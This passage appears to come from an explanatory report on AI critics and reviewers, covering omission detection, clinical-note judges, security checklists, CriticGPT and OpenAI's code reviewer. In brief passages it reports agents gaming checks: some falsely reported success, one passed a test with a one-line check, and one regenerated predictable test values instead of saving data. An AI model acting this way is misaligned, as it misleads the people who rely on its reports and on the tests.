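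The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single gap. Reasoning modestly helped the two models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without it, but the reasoning text was longer than the documents.

Three of the models also had to find lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had inserted into the poems and code. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. When they had to find missing lines, they scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a line from Harry Potter is conspicuous in a code change, while a missing line of code may have been ordinary.

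Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text as it writes. A deleted passage leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When they put a short marker wherever a line was missing, the three models' average scores rose from 67, 36 and 40 to 83, 52 and 62. This supports their idea, but the explanation remains a hypothesis because the markers also showed the models where to look, which would help any reader.

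The project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists the same 2025 models at the top. Their scores are a poor guide to current models, and a coding agent could now run a program to compare the complete and incomplete files. That would not help a critic reviewing a plan, because it has no complete version to compare the plan with.

### What critics miss in clinical notes

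The closest test to reviewing a plan comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. A critic checks the note against the transcript for faults, much as a plan's critic checks the plan against the owner's request. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such critics in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They build commercial evaluation tools, and one of the methods they recommend is their own, but they have published their prompts, test notes and results.

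The researchers first needed notes with known faults. Clinicians' notes could not serve as answer keys, because all 98 they checked differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made a second copy of each note with one planted error. This produced 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The main results cover 495 pairs, because the other five came from consultations used for development.

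Fox and colleagues built eight critics by combining three choices. All of them checked whether the note was faithful to the transcript, and some also checked whether it was complete. Each critic gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times with the results combined.

The researchers then measured how often a critic rated the faulty note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5. The eight critics scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The critic that did best on omissions checked for completeness, gave a score and judged each note eight times. It scored 0.94 on added or altered statements.

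In practice a critic sees only one version of a note and has to decide whether to flag it, and the critics did worse at this task. Two of them flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the complete ones. The best of the critics that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. A flag from these critics would be almost useless for judging whether a note was complete.

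All eight critics ran on one GPT model. When Fox and colleagues tried two of the designs on a Gemini model, omissions were again much harder to catch than added or altered statements. But one of the two now caught about 20% of omissions while raising false alarms on fewer than 4% of complete notes. The size of the weakness evidently depends on the model.

### Rewording, voting and automatic prompt search

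Telling a critic to report omissions helped in one test, but the critic still missed about three in four. Fox and colleagues tested a critic from their own company's product, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, as the critic caught 16.4% of omissions with it and 13.1% without it. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the figure to 25.6%. The critic wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three sets of instructions, so the explicit instruction improved detection without adding false alarms.

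Judging each note eight times and taking a vote, instead of judging it once, raised the paired score on omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Such a small gain is unsurprising if the hard part is thinking of the missing item, because a model that overlooks an allergy once may well overlook it eight times.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, tests each version on examples and keeps the ones that score better. One prompt scored 5.2 percentage points above the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points below the original on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, far less than the normal variation between runs. Anyone who tunes a critic's prompt on a few examples could easily be misled in the same way.

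An important limitation of the searches was that the critics could not reason while GEPA tested prompts. An earlier search had produced a prompt telling the critic to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Without reasoning, the critic could not do this, and the prompt performed about as badly as the others. When Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with reasoning, it was one of the two best methods in the study.

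### Listing the facts and checking each one

The other successful method splits the work into separate calls. One call reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. The next removes weak or duplicated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one. A further call checks whether the note contains each fact in full, in part or not at all. The pipeline flags a note if any fact graded critical is absent.

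| | Separate calls | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag gives the reader | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both methods did much better than the eight ordinary critics, although each still missed well over half of the omissions. They work because a critic asked "does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" only needs to search the note, whereas one asked "is anything missing?" must first think of the allergy. The step that lists the facts can name the allergy because the transcript mentions it, even though the note does not.

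A further test separated the effect of having a list from that of answering a closed check for each item. On 131 omissions, an ordinary critic scored 0.57 in the paired comparison. With the list of facts in its prompt, but still giving one overall score, it reached 0.63. With a separate verdict for every fact, it reached 0.79. The list alone therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and a critic with both the list and reasoning reached only 0.70. For the health app, this suggests that pasting the twelve requirements into the prompt and asking whether the plan is complete would lose most of the benefit. The critic should give a separate answer for each requirement, with the passage that supports it.

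A system can also miss omissions if it averages the answers. Notes with an omission contained on average 92.9% of the listed facts, close to the 95.3% in complete notes, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes whose average fell below a threshold, they caught 7.6% of omissions. When they instead used the same answers to flag any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms. Scoring a health-app plan by the share of requirements it meets would hide omissions in the same way.

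Checking a list of facts is a poor way to find commissions (added or altered statements), because a text can include every listed fact and still contain an invented one. In the paired comparison, the method with separate calls scored only 0.66 on commissions, below all eight ordinary critics, while the single prompt scored 0.98. Anyone who uses separate calls also needs a critic that checks what the text says.

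Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission, and the results were less clear. The method with separate calls now flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no fault, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since real notes leave out more than the carefully completed test notes did. After the researchers chose a new threshold for the single prompt, it caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. A team that adopts such a critic should therefore set the critic's thresholds using the team's own documents.

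### Omissions that still escape

Both methods almost always missed an omission when the fact was absent from its main place but appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis. Of 57 such omissions, the method with separate calls caught none and the single prompt caught 4. The single prompt caught 80 of the 150 omissions in which the fact had disappeared entirely.

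A stray mention is more dangerous in a plan than in such a note, which is arguably complete because a persistent reader will eventually find the fact. Suppose the introduction to the health-app plan promised "a full record of who opens each result", but none of the steps created one. A critic checking whether the plan mentions an access log would answer yes. It would be better to ask which step creates the log. Fox and colleagues similarly propose checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tested this.

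An omission also goes unnoticed if the item never gets onto the list. In a test on consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the listing step found 646 of 650 known facts, but those facts were all in the transcripts. The owner of a health app might never mention the need to undo a database change, and even careful reading would not put it on the list. Such requirements have to come from another source, such as a security standard or the team's release rules.

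Finally, a critic may conclude that something is absent when it has seen only part of the material. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. None of the titles shown included the phrase, so the right answer was "no" if they came from the complete index and "unknown" if they were only the top 20 search results.

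Without special instructions, the three models wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence did not cover the question. They had most trouble when they had to infer from the kind of source that the evidence was partial. Under the four main kinds of instruction, they recognised at most 28% of these cases. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their overall accuracy but did not solve this problem.

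A critic that searches a few files and finds no access log could make the same mistake, as could one that treats a completed checklist as proof that a plan lacks nothing. The first case is fairly simple to fix: the critic should report where it looked and use "not met" only after reading every place the item could be.

### Whether people have the same weakness

People may not share the models' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed messages to patients that an AI had drafted and the researchers had altered. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only about a quarter to a third of each.

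An older experiment is less encouraging. *Fault trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, studied how people use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into categories. Participants were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of a tree. Adding detail to the tree made little difference to their perceptions, but they thought a category more important when the researchers split it into two branches without changing its content.

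The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Biro and colleagues counted how many planted faults people caught, while the fault-tree experiment measured how people's estimates changed when part of the tree was missing. The physicians' equal rates also don't show that they were good at finding omissions, because they missed most faults of both kinds. Much of the models' imbalance came from being good at spotting commissions, since they caught 71% to 86% of the wrong words in the synonym test.

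Familiarity may explain some of the remaining difference. A physician who often answers patients' messages knows roughly what a safe reply should include and can notice when part of it is missing. People reading a fault tree may rely on the categories it supplies instead of coming up with others. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same people both tasks.

A plan with neat headings for security, privacy and release could, like a fault tree, lead an approver to check that each section is sensible without asking what else the plan should contain. People can still find many omissions when they look for them, as Fagan's inspection teams did with checklists.

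## Checking a plan against security, privacy and release requirements

Somebody has to give a critic the requirements before it can answer a closed check for each one. The critics that Fox and colleagues tested could take theirs from a transcript, but a software plan's requirements have to come from the owner's request, published standards, the law and the people who will run the software.

### The procedure

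A critic can check a plan in five steps:

1. Collect the requirements, keeping the source and exact wording of each. Split any requirement that makes two demands.
2. Decide which ones apply to this plan, and write down a reason for leaving out each of the others.
3. Turn each remaining requirement into one closed check that asks about an action, such as "Does a step delete the stored copies when the patient stops sharing?"
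4. Find the passage that meets the requirement and quote it. Answer "met" only if an engineer who did exactly what the passage describes would satisfy the requirement. Otherwise answer "not met", and note whether the plan has nothing on the subject or only an unclear sentence.
5. Report every "not met", however many other requirements the plan meets, with the change or decision that would settle it.

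A mistake in the second step is hard to notice later, because a requirement that the critic wrongly sets aside never produces a finding. The approver should therefore see the reasons for leaving requirements out. In the fourth step, a simple program can confirm that each quoted passage appears in the plan, but not that it is relevant.

All twelve of the health-app owner's requirements apply. The table shows the check for one requirement that the plan meets and for each of the four gaps.

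| Closed check | Closest passage in the plan | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the doctor enter a one-time code before a result opens? | "the doctor enters a one-time code before the result opens" | Met |
| Does every link stop working after a set time? | "a long random string that no one can guess" | Not met |
| Does a step record who opened a result, and when? | None | Not met |
| Does a step delete the stored copies when the patient stops sharing? | "the patient can switch off sharing at any time" | Not met |
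| Does a step reverse the database change if the release fails? | "removes the old columns" | Not met |

A careless check could easily miss the deletion gap. If the critic checked only whether the patient can stop sharing, it would find the sentence about switching off sharing and mark the requirement as met.

Revision can make the gap harder to see. Suppose the planner responds to the finding by adding, "The app manages shared copies in line with the company's retention policy." A critic that checks whether the plan covers retention will now pass it. But an engineer couldn't implement this sentence, because it doesn't specify what triggers deletion or the deadline for it. The policy may specify both, so the critic should open it and quote the rule. If the critic can't find a rule, it should still mark the requirement "not met".

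Templates can produce the same kind of empty coverage. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes an AI agent that drafts software design documents at a large company. When its templates contained only headings and brief placeholders, the drafts had all the right sections but little content. The system makes the agent mark gaps instead of filling them with plausible text. This would also suit a planner, since a critic can find a marked gap immediately. The agent's documents scored 100% on the study's own completeness scale, yet 11 of the 13 practitioners interviewed opposed using output that no person had reviewed.

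### Security requirements

There are long public lists of security requirements. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes one for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). The current version, 5.0.0, came out on 30 May 2025. Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* counts about 350 requirements in 17 categories. The standard is available in spreadsheet and machine-readable versions, so a team can load the requirements straight into a critic.

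Each requirement has a number, which OWASP recommends citing with the version, as in v5.0.0-1.2.5, because the numbers may change between versions. A critic should therefore work from the list itself rather than rely on its model's recall of an older edition. The wording also needs some adaptation, because ASVS requirements are written for testers verifying what an application does, whereas a plan's critic can check only whether some step would make the application do it. Requirement 1.2.5 covers both protection against a type of attack and the technique to use, so it would need two closed checks.

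Many of the 350 requirements won't apply to a link-sharing feature, but a few would improve the owner's list. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends refusing access by default and checking permission on every request. The health-app plan requires a code before a result opens but includes no later check. A doctor who leaves the page open could perhaps keep loading results after the patient switches off sharing. The owner's twelve requirements don't cover this case.

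Models often write insecure code unless the prompt states the security requirements. In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models 119 coding tasks across five programming languages. Each task had a particular weakness to avoid. When the models received only the task, 45% to 55% of the programs that compiled were secure.

The researchers then tried a system that automates much of the procedure above. One agent plans the program. A "security advisor" picks up to three groups of weaknesses that the task might involve, looks up the relevant guidance in a collection drawn from official standards, and rewrites it as instructions for this program. It also inspects a first draft of the code for further risks. A reviewer then checks the new code against the instructions and sends faults back, at most twice. With this system, 66% to 79% of the programs that compiled were secure.

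The rewriting may matter a good deal. An older system that supplied general security guidance cut GPT-4o's share of working programs from 81% to 34%, while Yu and colleagues' system left it at 80%. But their system adds planning, tailored advice and review together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

These figures are also a poor guide to which controls a checklist should put first. The tests show whether a program has the weakness, but not whether a control, such as a permission check, is missing or doesn't work. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old, so current rates may be quite different.

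### Privacy and release requirements

Privacy requirements depend more on the particular case. Whether an app may keep an encrypted copy of a blood test can depend on why and for how long it keeps the copy, what the patient agreed to and who can read it. European data-protection law requires organisations to write an impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The assessment covers the purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary for that purpose, the risks to people and the measures to address those risks.

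A critic can check whether the plan gives a purpose, a deletion rule and a list of recipients for each kind of data. Judging whether those answers are good enough is harder. The health-app plan gives "speed" as its purpose for storing copies. A privacy specialist might ask whether opening a laboratory result is ever slow enough to justify keeping a second copy of someone's medical data. If the team dropped the copies, it would no longer need a rule for deleting them.

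Release requirements deal with what happens when the team has misjudged something. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the world in which software runs and the simplified model of it that developers test against. In the health-app plan, the copy of the live database is such a model. The migration can pass every test on the copy and still fail on the live database while patients are using it. The paper recommends limiting the impact of a release and using evidence from real use to revise the requirements and tests. Releasing to a small group, watching for errors and being able to undo the release all help with this.

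Checking release steps separately can also miss how they affect one another. The plan releases the feature to a small group of users first, as the owner requires. But if everyone else still runs the previous version during that stage, their app needs the old columns that the migration removes. A critic should check the order of the steps as well as each step alone, and identify which versions of the app are running at each point.

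Release rules often cover ownership too. The health-app plan alerts the team if errors rise, which is all the owner asked for. A stricter requirement would name the person who responds and specify what they may do without approval, such as switching off the feature.

### When a plan mentions everything

A team could automate part of this work by checking that every requirement at least appears in the plan. In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) built such a check for agents that run unattended. A model turns the user's goal into a plan in which every step has a test, and the agent can report success only after the tests pass. This guarantees a correct result only if the tests are sound and together cover the whole goal.

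In 84 early runs, the agents falsely reported success three times, always because a weak model had written a plan that departed from the goal. One goal required a file called hello.py, but the plan tested for hellopy.py. Another required a program that would reject five kinds of dangerous input. The plan's only test for this was whether the program raised an error, and the agent passed it with a one-line check.

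Deng's remedy is a 61-line script that compares the words of the goal with those of the plan before work starts. It searches the plan for every Python filename in the goal. If the goal mentions tests or rejecting bad input, it also searches the plan for matching words. If the plan passes, a model looks for gaps in meaning.

The script rejected all three faulty plans. But the rule about bad input, as Deng describes it in an appendix, needs only one matching word, such as "ValueError". A plan that reduced five rejections to one could satisfy that rule if it got the filename right.

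In the main experiment, 0.95% of 1,050 runs ended in a false report of success, against 25% for a similar system that did not enforce its tests. The rate was low largely because the two-stage coverage check stopped 866 of the runs before the agent did any work. Only 85 runs ended in a genuine success, against 293 for the other system, and none of those 85 came from the 750 runs on real software projects. In a smaller trial, the check also blocked 7 of 35 runs in which the agent would have produced correct work.

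Ten false successes still got through. Deng acknowledges that the script checks only wording, so a plan can contain all the right words and mean something else. The health-app planner could satisfy a simple word check with one sentence: "This release leaves out link expiry, access logs, deletion and rollback."

Even a plan that properly covers every requirement may not work. For example, its script for reversing the database change might crash. The critic can confirm that the plan includes the script, but only running it on a copy of the database would show whether it restores the old columns.

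### When a fixed rule should replace a critic

Some requirements can be checked without a language model. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four models as critics of answers that cited internet standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The critics received the title, date and abstract of both standards and, in most conditions, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

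| Critic | Outdated citations caught with a correct record (of 48) | The 24 removed from the record: caught without the record | The same 24: caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47 | 13 | 0 |
| Lookup in the record, no model | 48 | – | 0 |

The critics did no better than a simple lookup when the record was correct. When it was incomplete, they missed many faults they had caught from the documents alone, usually without reporting any problem. They still missed these faults after the record's wording was changed from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded".

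Warning the critics that the record was incomplete brought three of them back to roughly the level they had reached without it, but it also brought back their false alarms. Without the record, the four critics had wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the correct record, three of them flagged none and Claude flagged 4. Shah and colleagues tested only one kind of error in one collection, where a new standard often has nearly the same title as the old one, so critics working from the documents alone may do worse on contracts or company policies.

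A fixed rule should replace the critic when a program can answer the question by reading a complete record or running code. For example, a program can check whether every link in the database has an expiry date, or whether the reversal script restores the old columns, and it will give the same answer each time. A critic is more useful when the answer depends on meaning, such as whether the consent screen makes clear to a patient what the doctor will see.

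If the record may have gaps, it would be sensible to run the lookup and also have the critic read the documents separately, without seeing the record. A person could then investigate any disagreement. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a critic is most useful when it can contradict the record.

Software can also enforce a rule directly. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta places at the point where its programs access data. The health app could similarly require an expiry date on every link it creates. The critic would then only need to check that the plan uses the standard way of creating links.

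### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has also automated much of the review that comes before a product's release. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had checked whether almost every new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and had to approve it before it reached billions of users.

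Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements that address them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback.

The system handles the first two steps of the procedure, collecting requirements and deciding which apply, and leaves the checking to the people who want to launch. It also depends on their answers, so if a team forgets to mention that a feature stores copies of messages, the system may never list a deletion rule. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

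Meta disputed the report, saying it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, although the documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer spoke of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. But in October 2025, The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported that the company was cutting its risk team and automating most of its manual assessments. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks.

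Meta's own account from March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), gives experts a larger role. Protti is the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. According to this account, AI now fills in forms, identifies the requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI makes the first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact questions.

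Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year under hundreds of changing data-protection laws, so AI has an obvious use here. Protti says the results are better but gives no figures for how many problems the AI or the experts miss. Without those figures, people outside the company can't tell whether the new reviews are more thorough or only faster.

### Requirements that nobody listed

A critic can check a plan correctly against every item on a list and still pass a bad plan if the list omits a requirement, even one that the team's own software enforces. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, asked AI models for 1,860 test plans for computer-chip designs. The model provider's system accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine passed the checks that preceded running the plans. The software that ran the plans enforced a rule about resetting the chip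 that the researchers had left out of both the instructions and the initial format check. Their own sample plan also broke the rule, so running it through the whole process beforehand would have exposed the problem.

More often, people know the rule but haven't written it down. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. Nobody had thought to specify that the program must actually save the values. The agent noticed that the test values were predictable, so it had the program regenerate them on demand instead of storing them. The result was six times faster and passed every correctness test.

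Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify a list of requirements as complete. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. They also discover what they want as they use a product. For example, an owner may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent issues its first four-figure refund. And nobody can examine every situation the software will meet. Adding critics doesn't remove the problem if they all read the same incomplete list.

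A team can still add to its list before the critic starts. In threat modelling, people trace how data move through a system and ask at each point who could misuse them and what could go wrong. For the health app, they might ask what happens if a relative picks up the patient's unlocked phone. The owner's list allows only the patient to create a link, but the app can't distinguish the relative from the patient. The team could add a requirement that the app ask for a passcode before creating a link. A model can help by proposing threats, much as Yu and colleagues' security advisor proposes weaknesses, but the owner still has to decide which threats matter.

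A specialist can supply requirements that neither the owner nor an engineer would think of. Someone who works in a medical laboratory knows that laboratories sometimes correct a result after sending it out. The health-app plan stores a copy of each shared result, so after a correction the doctor could still be reading the old one. The plan could meet all twelve of the owner's requirements without anyone noticing this problem. Once the specialist points it out, the owner could add a requirement that when the laboratory corrects a result, the app replaces every shared copy and notifies the doctor.

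## How many faults critics catch and what their false alarms cost

Each requirement a team adds to its list helps a critic find more faults, but it also gives the critic another chance to report a fault that isn't there, and somebody then has to spend time on the false alarm. Researchers measure these effects with recall, the share of real faults that the critic finds, and precision, the share of its reported faults that are real.

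### Trading precision for recall

Suppose a team has ten plans with 40 real faults among them, and runs the same critic on all ten with three different instructions. The results might look like this invented example:

| Instruction to the critic | Findings | Real faults | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only serious faults you are sure of | 15 | 12 | 3 | 30% | 80% |
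| Report probable faults | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% | 55% |
| Report anything that might be a fault | 100 | 28 | 72 | 70% | 28% |

The critic finds 16 more real faults with the broadest instruction than with the strictest, but the team has to review 85 more findings to get them. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same pattern at OpenAI when they varied a code reviewer's instructions in this way.

Precision also depends on how often the work is faulty. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an automated verifier checked 229 retail tasks that AI agents had finished. It rejected 83 of the 137 tasks with a wrong outcome, a recall of 61%, and 16 of the 92 with a right one, so its precision was 84% (83 of 99 rejections). More than half of these tasks had gone wrong. If only one in ten had, and the verifier had made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would have been 28%. A critic's precision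 should therefore fall as the planner improves, even if nobody changes the critic.

### When a finding is worth showing

Whether a precision of 28% is too low depends on how much the real findings save and how much the false ones cost. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the two with this formula:

> P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

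P(correct) is the probability that a finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. A finding is worth showing if the result is above zero. OpenAI gives no values, so suppose that a correct finding saves 120 minutes of later repairs, checking any finding takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. A finding with an even chance of being right is then worth 60 − 15 − 15 = 30 minutes. If P is the chance of being right, the general result is:

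> 120P − 15 − 30(1 − P) = 150P − 45

This is zero when P is 0.3, so a finding with less than a 30% chance of being right takes more time than it saves.

At these values, the strictest instruction in the table saves the team 1,125 minutes, the middle one saves 1,500, and the broadest loses 300. The broadest instruction's precision is just below the break-even point, but if its findings include all 40 from the middle instruction, only 6 of the 60 extra ones are real. So it is better to apply the rule to each finding than to the critic's average.

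The break-even point falls as the stakes rise. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that one developer would have saved 30 minutes at deployment by reading a plan section they had skipped. With 30 minutes at stake and the other values unchanged, a finding needs a 75% chance of being right to be worth showing. If the health-app team would need 20 hours to recover from its irreversible database change, a warning about that change needs only a 4% chance. A critic with one confidence threshold for all faults would handle at least one of these cases badly. Some findings, such as a typing error in a comment, aren't worth showing even when they are certainly right, because checking them takes longer than fixing them would save.

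Checking time is hard to predict. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong and discovering after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes an hour instead of 15 minutes, the break-even chance in the example doubles to 60%. An engineer who stopped after 15 minutes would also have recorded the comment as a false alarm, making the reviewer's measured precision too low.

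OpenAI chose to favor precision over recall in its deployed reviewer because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In the automated checks it uses while training models, it favors recall, since no person has to read those findings. A critic whose findings go only to a planner is somewhere in between. Its false alarms don't frustrate anyone, but they could lead the planner to change something that was already right.

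### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI had met the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well in such comparisons.

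Training on human approval can reward critiques that merely sound expert. This design reduces that risk because the contractor who inserted a bug knew where it was and could tell whether a critique had found it.

For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same code by hand. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library or faced a hard bug.

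In a second result, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. This figure is harder to interpret because the paper's abstract compares the critiques with ones written by people, while OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), compares them with ones written by ChatGPT.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance by having the model write many critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for length.

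When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments and only sometimes added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented bugs but were no more complete, so the contractors mostly improved precision.

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, other people reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that harshly. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the two figures don't show a fourfold improvement. Some of the reviewers' decisions may also have been wrong, since OpenAI found that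 people sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about an invented fault.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the programs were short pieces of code without the surrounding project.

### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

The reviewer that OpenAI described in December 2025 can search a project's whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues tested the effect of this access by giving GPT-5 either the proposed change alone or the change with the repository and the ability to run code. With the extra access, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

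Changing a critic's instructions usually trades precision for recall or the reverse, but giving it better information can improve both. For example, a critic that can read the health app's existing code could check whether the app already logs every access to a laboratory result, and so whether the access log missing from the plan is a real gap or a false alarm.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean it is slightly less accurate on Codex's code, or that people respond differently to comments on code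 they didn't write.

A controlled test gives more reason for concern about code written by models. The researchers collected faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation a new reviewer could use. Even with a small budget, the new reviewer found a large share of these faults, and extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. But it found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in human code, and that share fell faster as the budget shrank. One possible reason is that the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so the writer and reviewer may share errors. Many teams have a similar arrangement. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written changes that an AI had reviewed, and in 208,145 of them the same product wrote and reviewed the change.

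The test includes only faults that somebody already knew about, so it can't measure what share of all faults the reviewer finds. If the reviewer used its extra time to discover a new fault, that fault didn't count.

### Why an edit doesn't prove that a finding was right

Edit rates are easy to collect, but an author may change the code because agreeing is quicker than checking. OpenAI says that authors often use Codex to make these edits, so they may not have studied the problem themselves. An edit can also respond to a real fault without fixing it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database field limited to 200 characters. Claude Code correctly warned that longer entries would cause trouble and suggested raising the limit to 400. The human reviewer had asked for a type of field without such a limit. A developer who followed Claude Code's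 advice would have edited the code without removing the fault.

A finding that leads to no edit isn't necessarily wrong. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people, and the adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex than the adopted human ones did. But when the researchers traced the outcome of each conversation, they counted it as leading to no change if the team never merged the code, so a warning serious enough to make a team abandon its change would have counted as ignored.

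Some definitions of precision make the problem worse. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith measure the precision of their company's code reviewer by the share of its suggestions that developers incorporated. They count a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a reviewer that never commented would score 100%.

Merge rates are also hard to interpret. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that teams merged 45.2% of changes that only AI agents had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They blame noisy comments, because in 60% of the abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with important problems. But they didn't check whether the comments on merged changes were less noisy. Teams may also leave less important changes to AI reviewers,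 and a good reviewer should sometimes stop a merge.

### Independent tests on code

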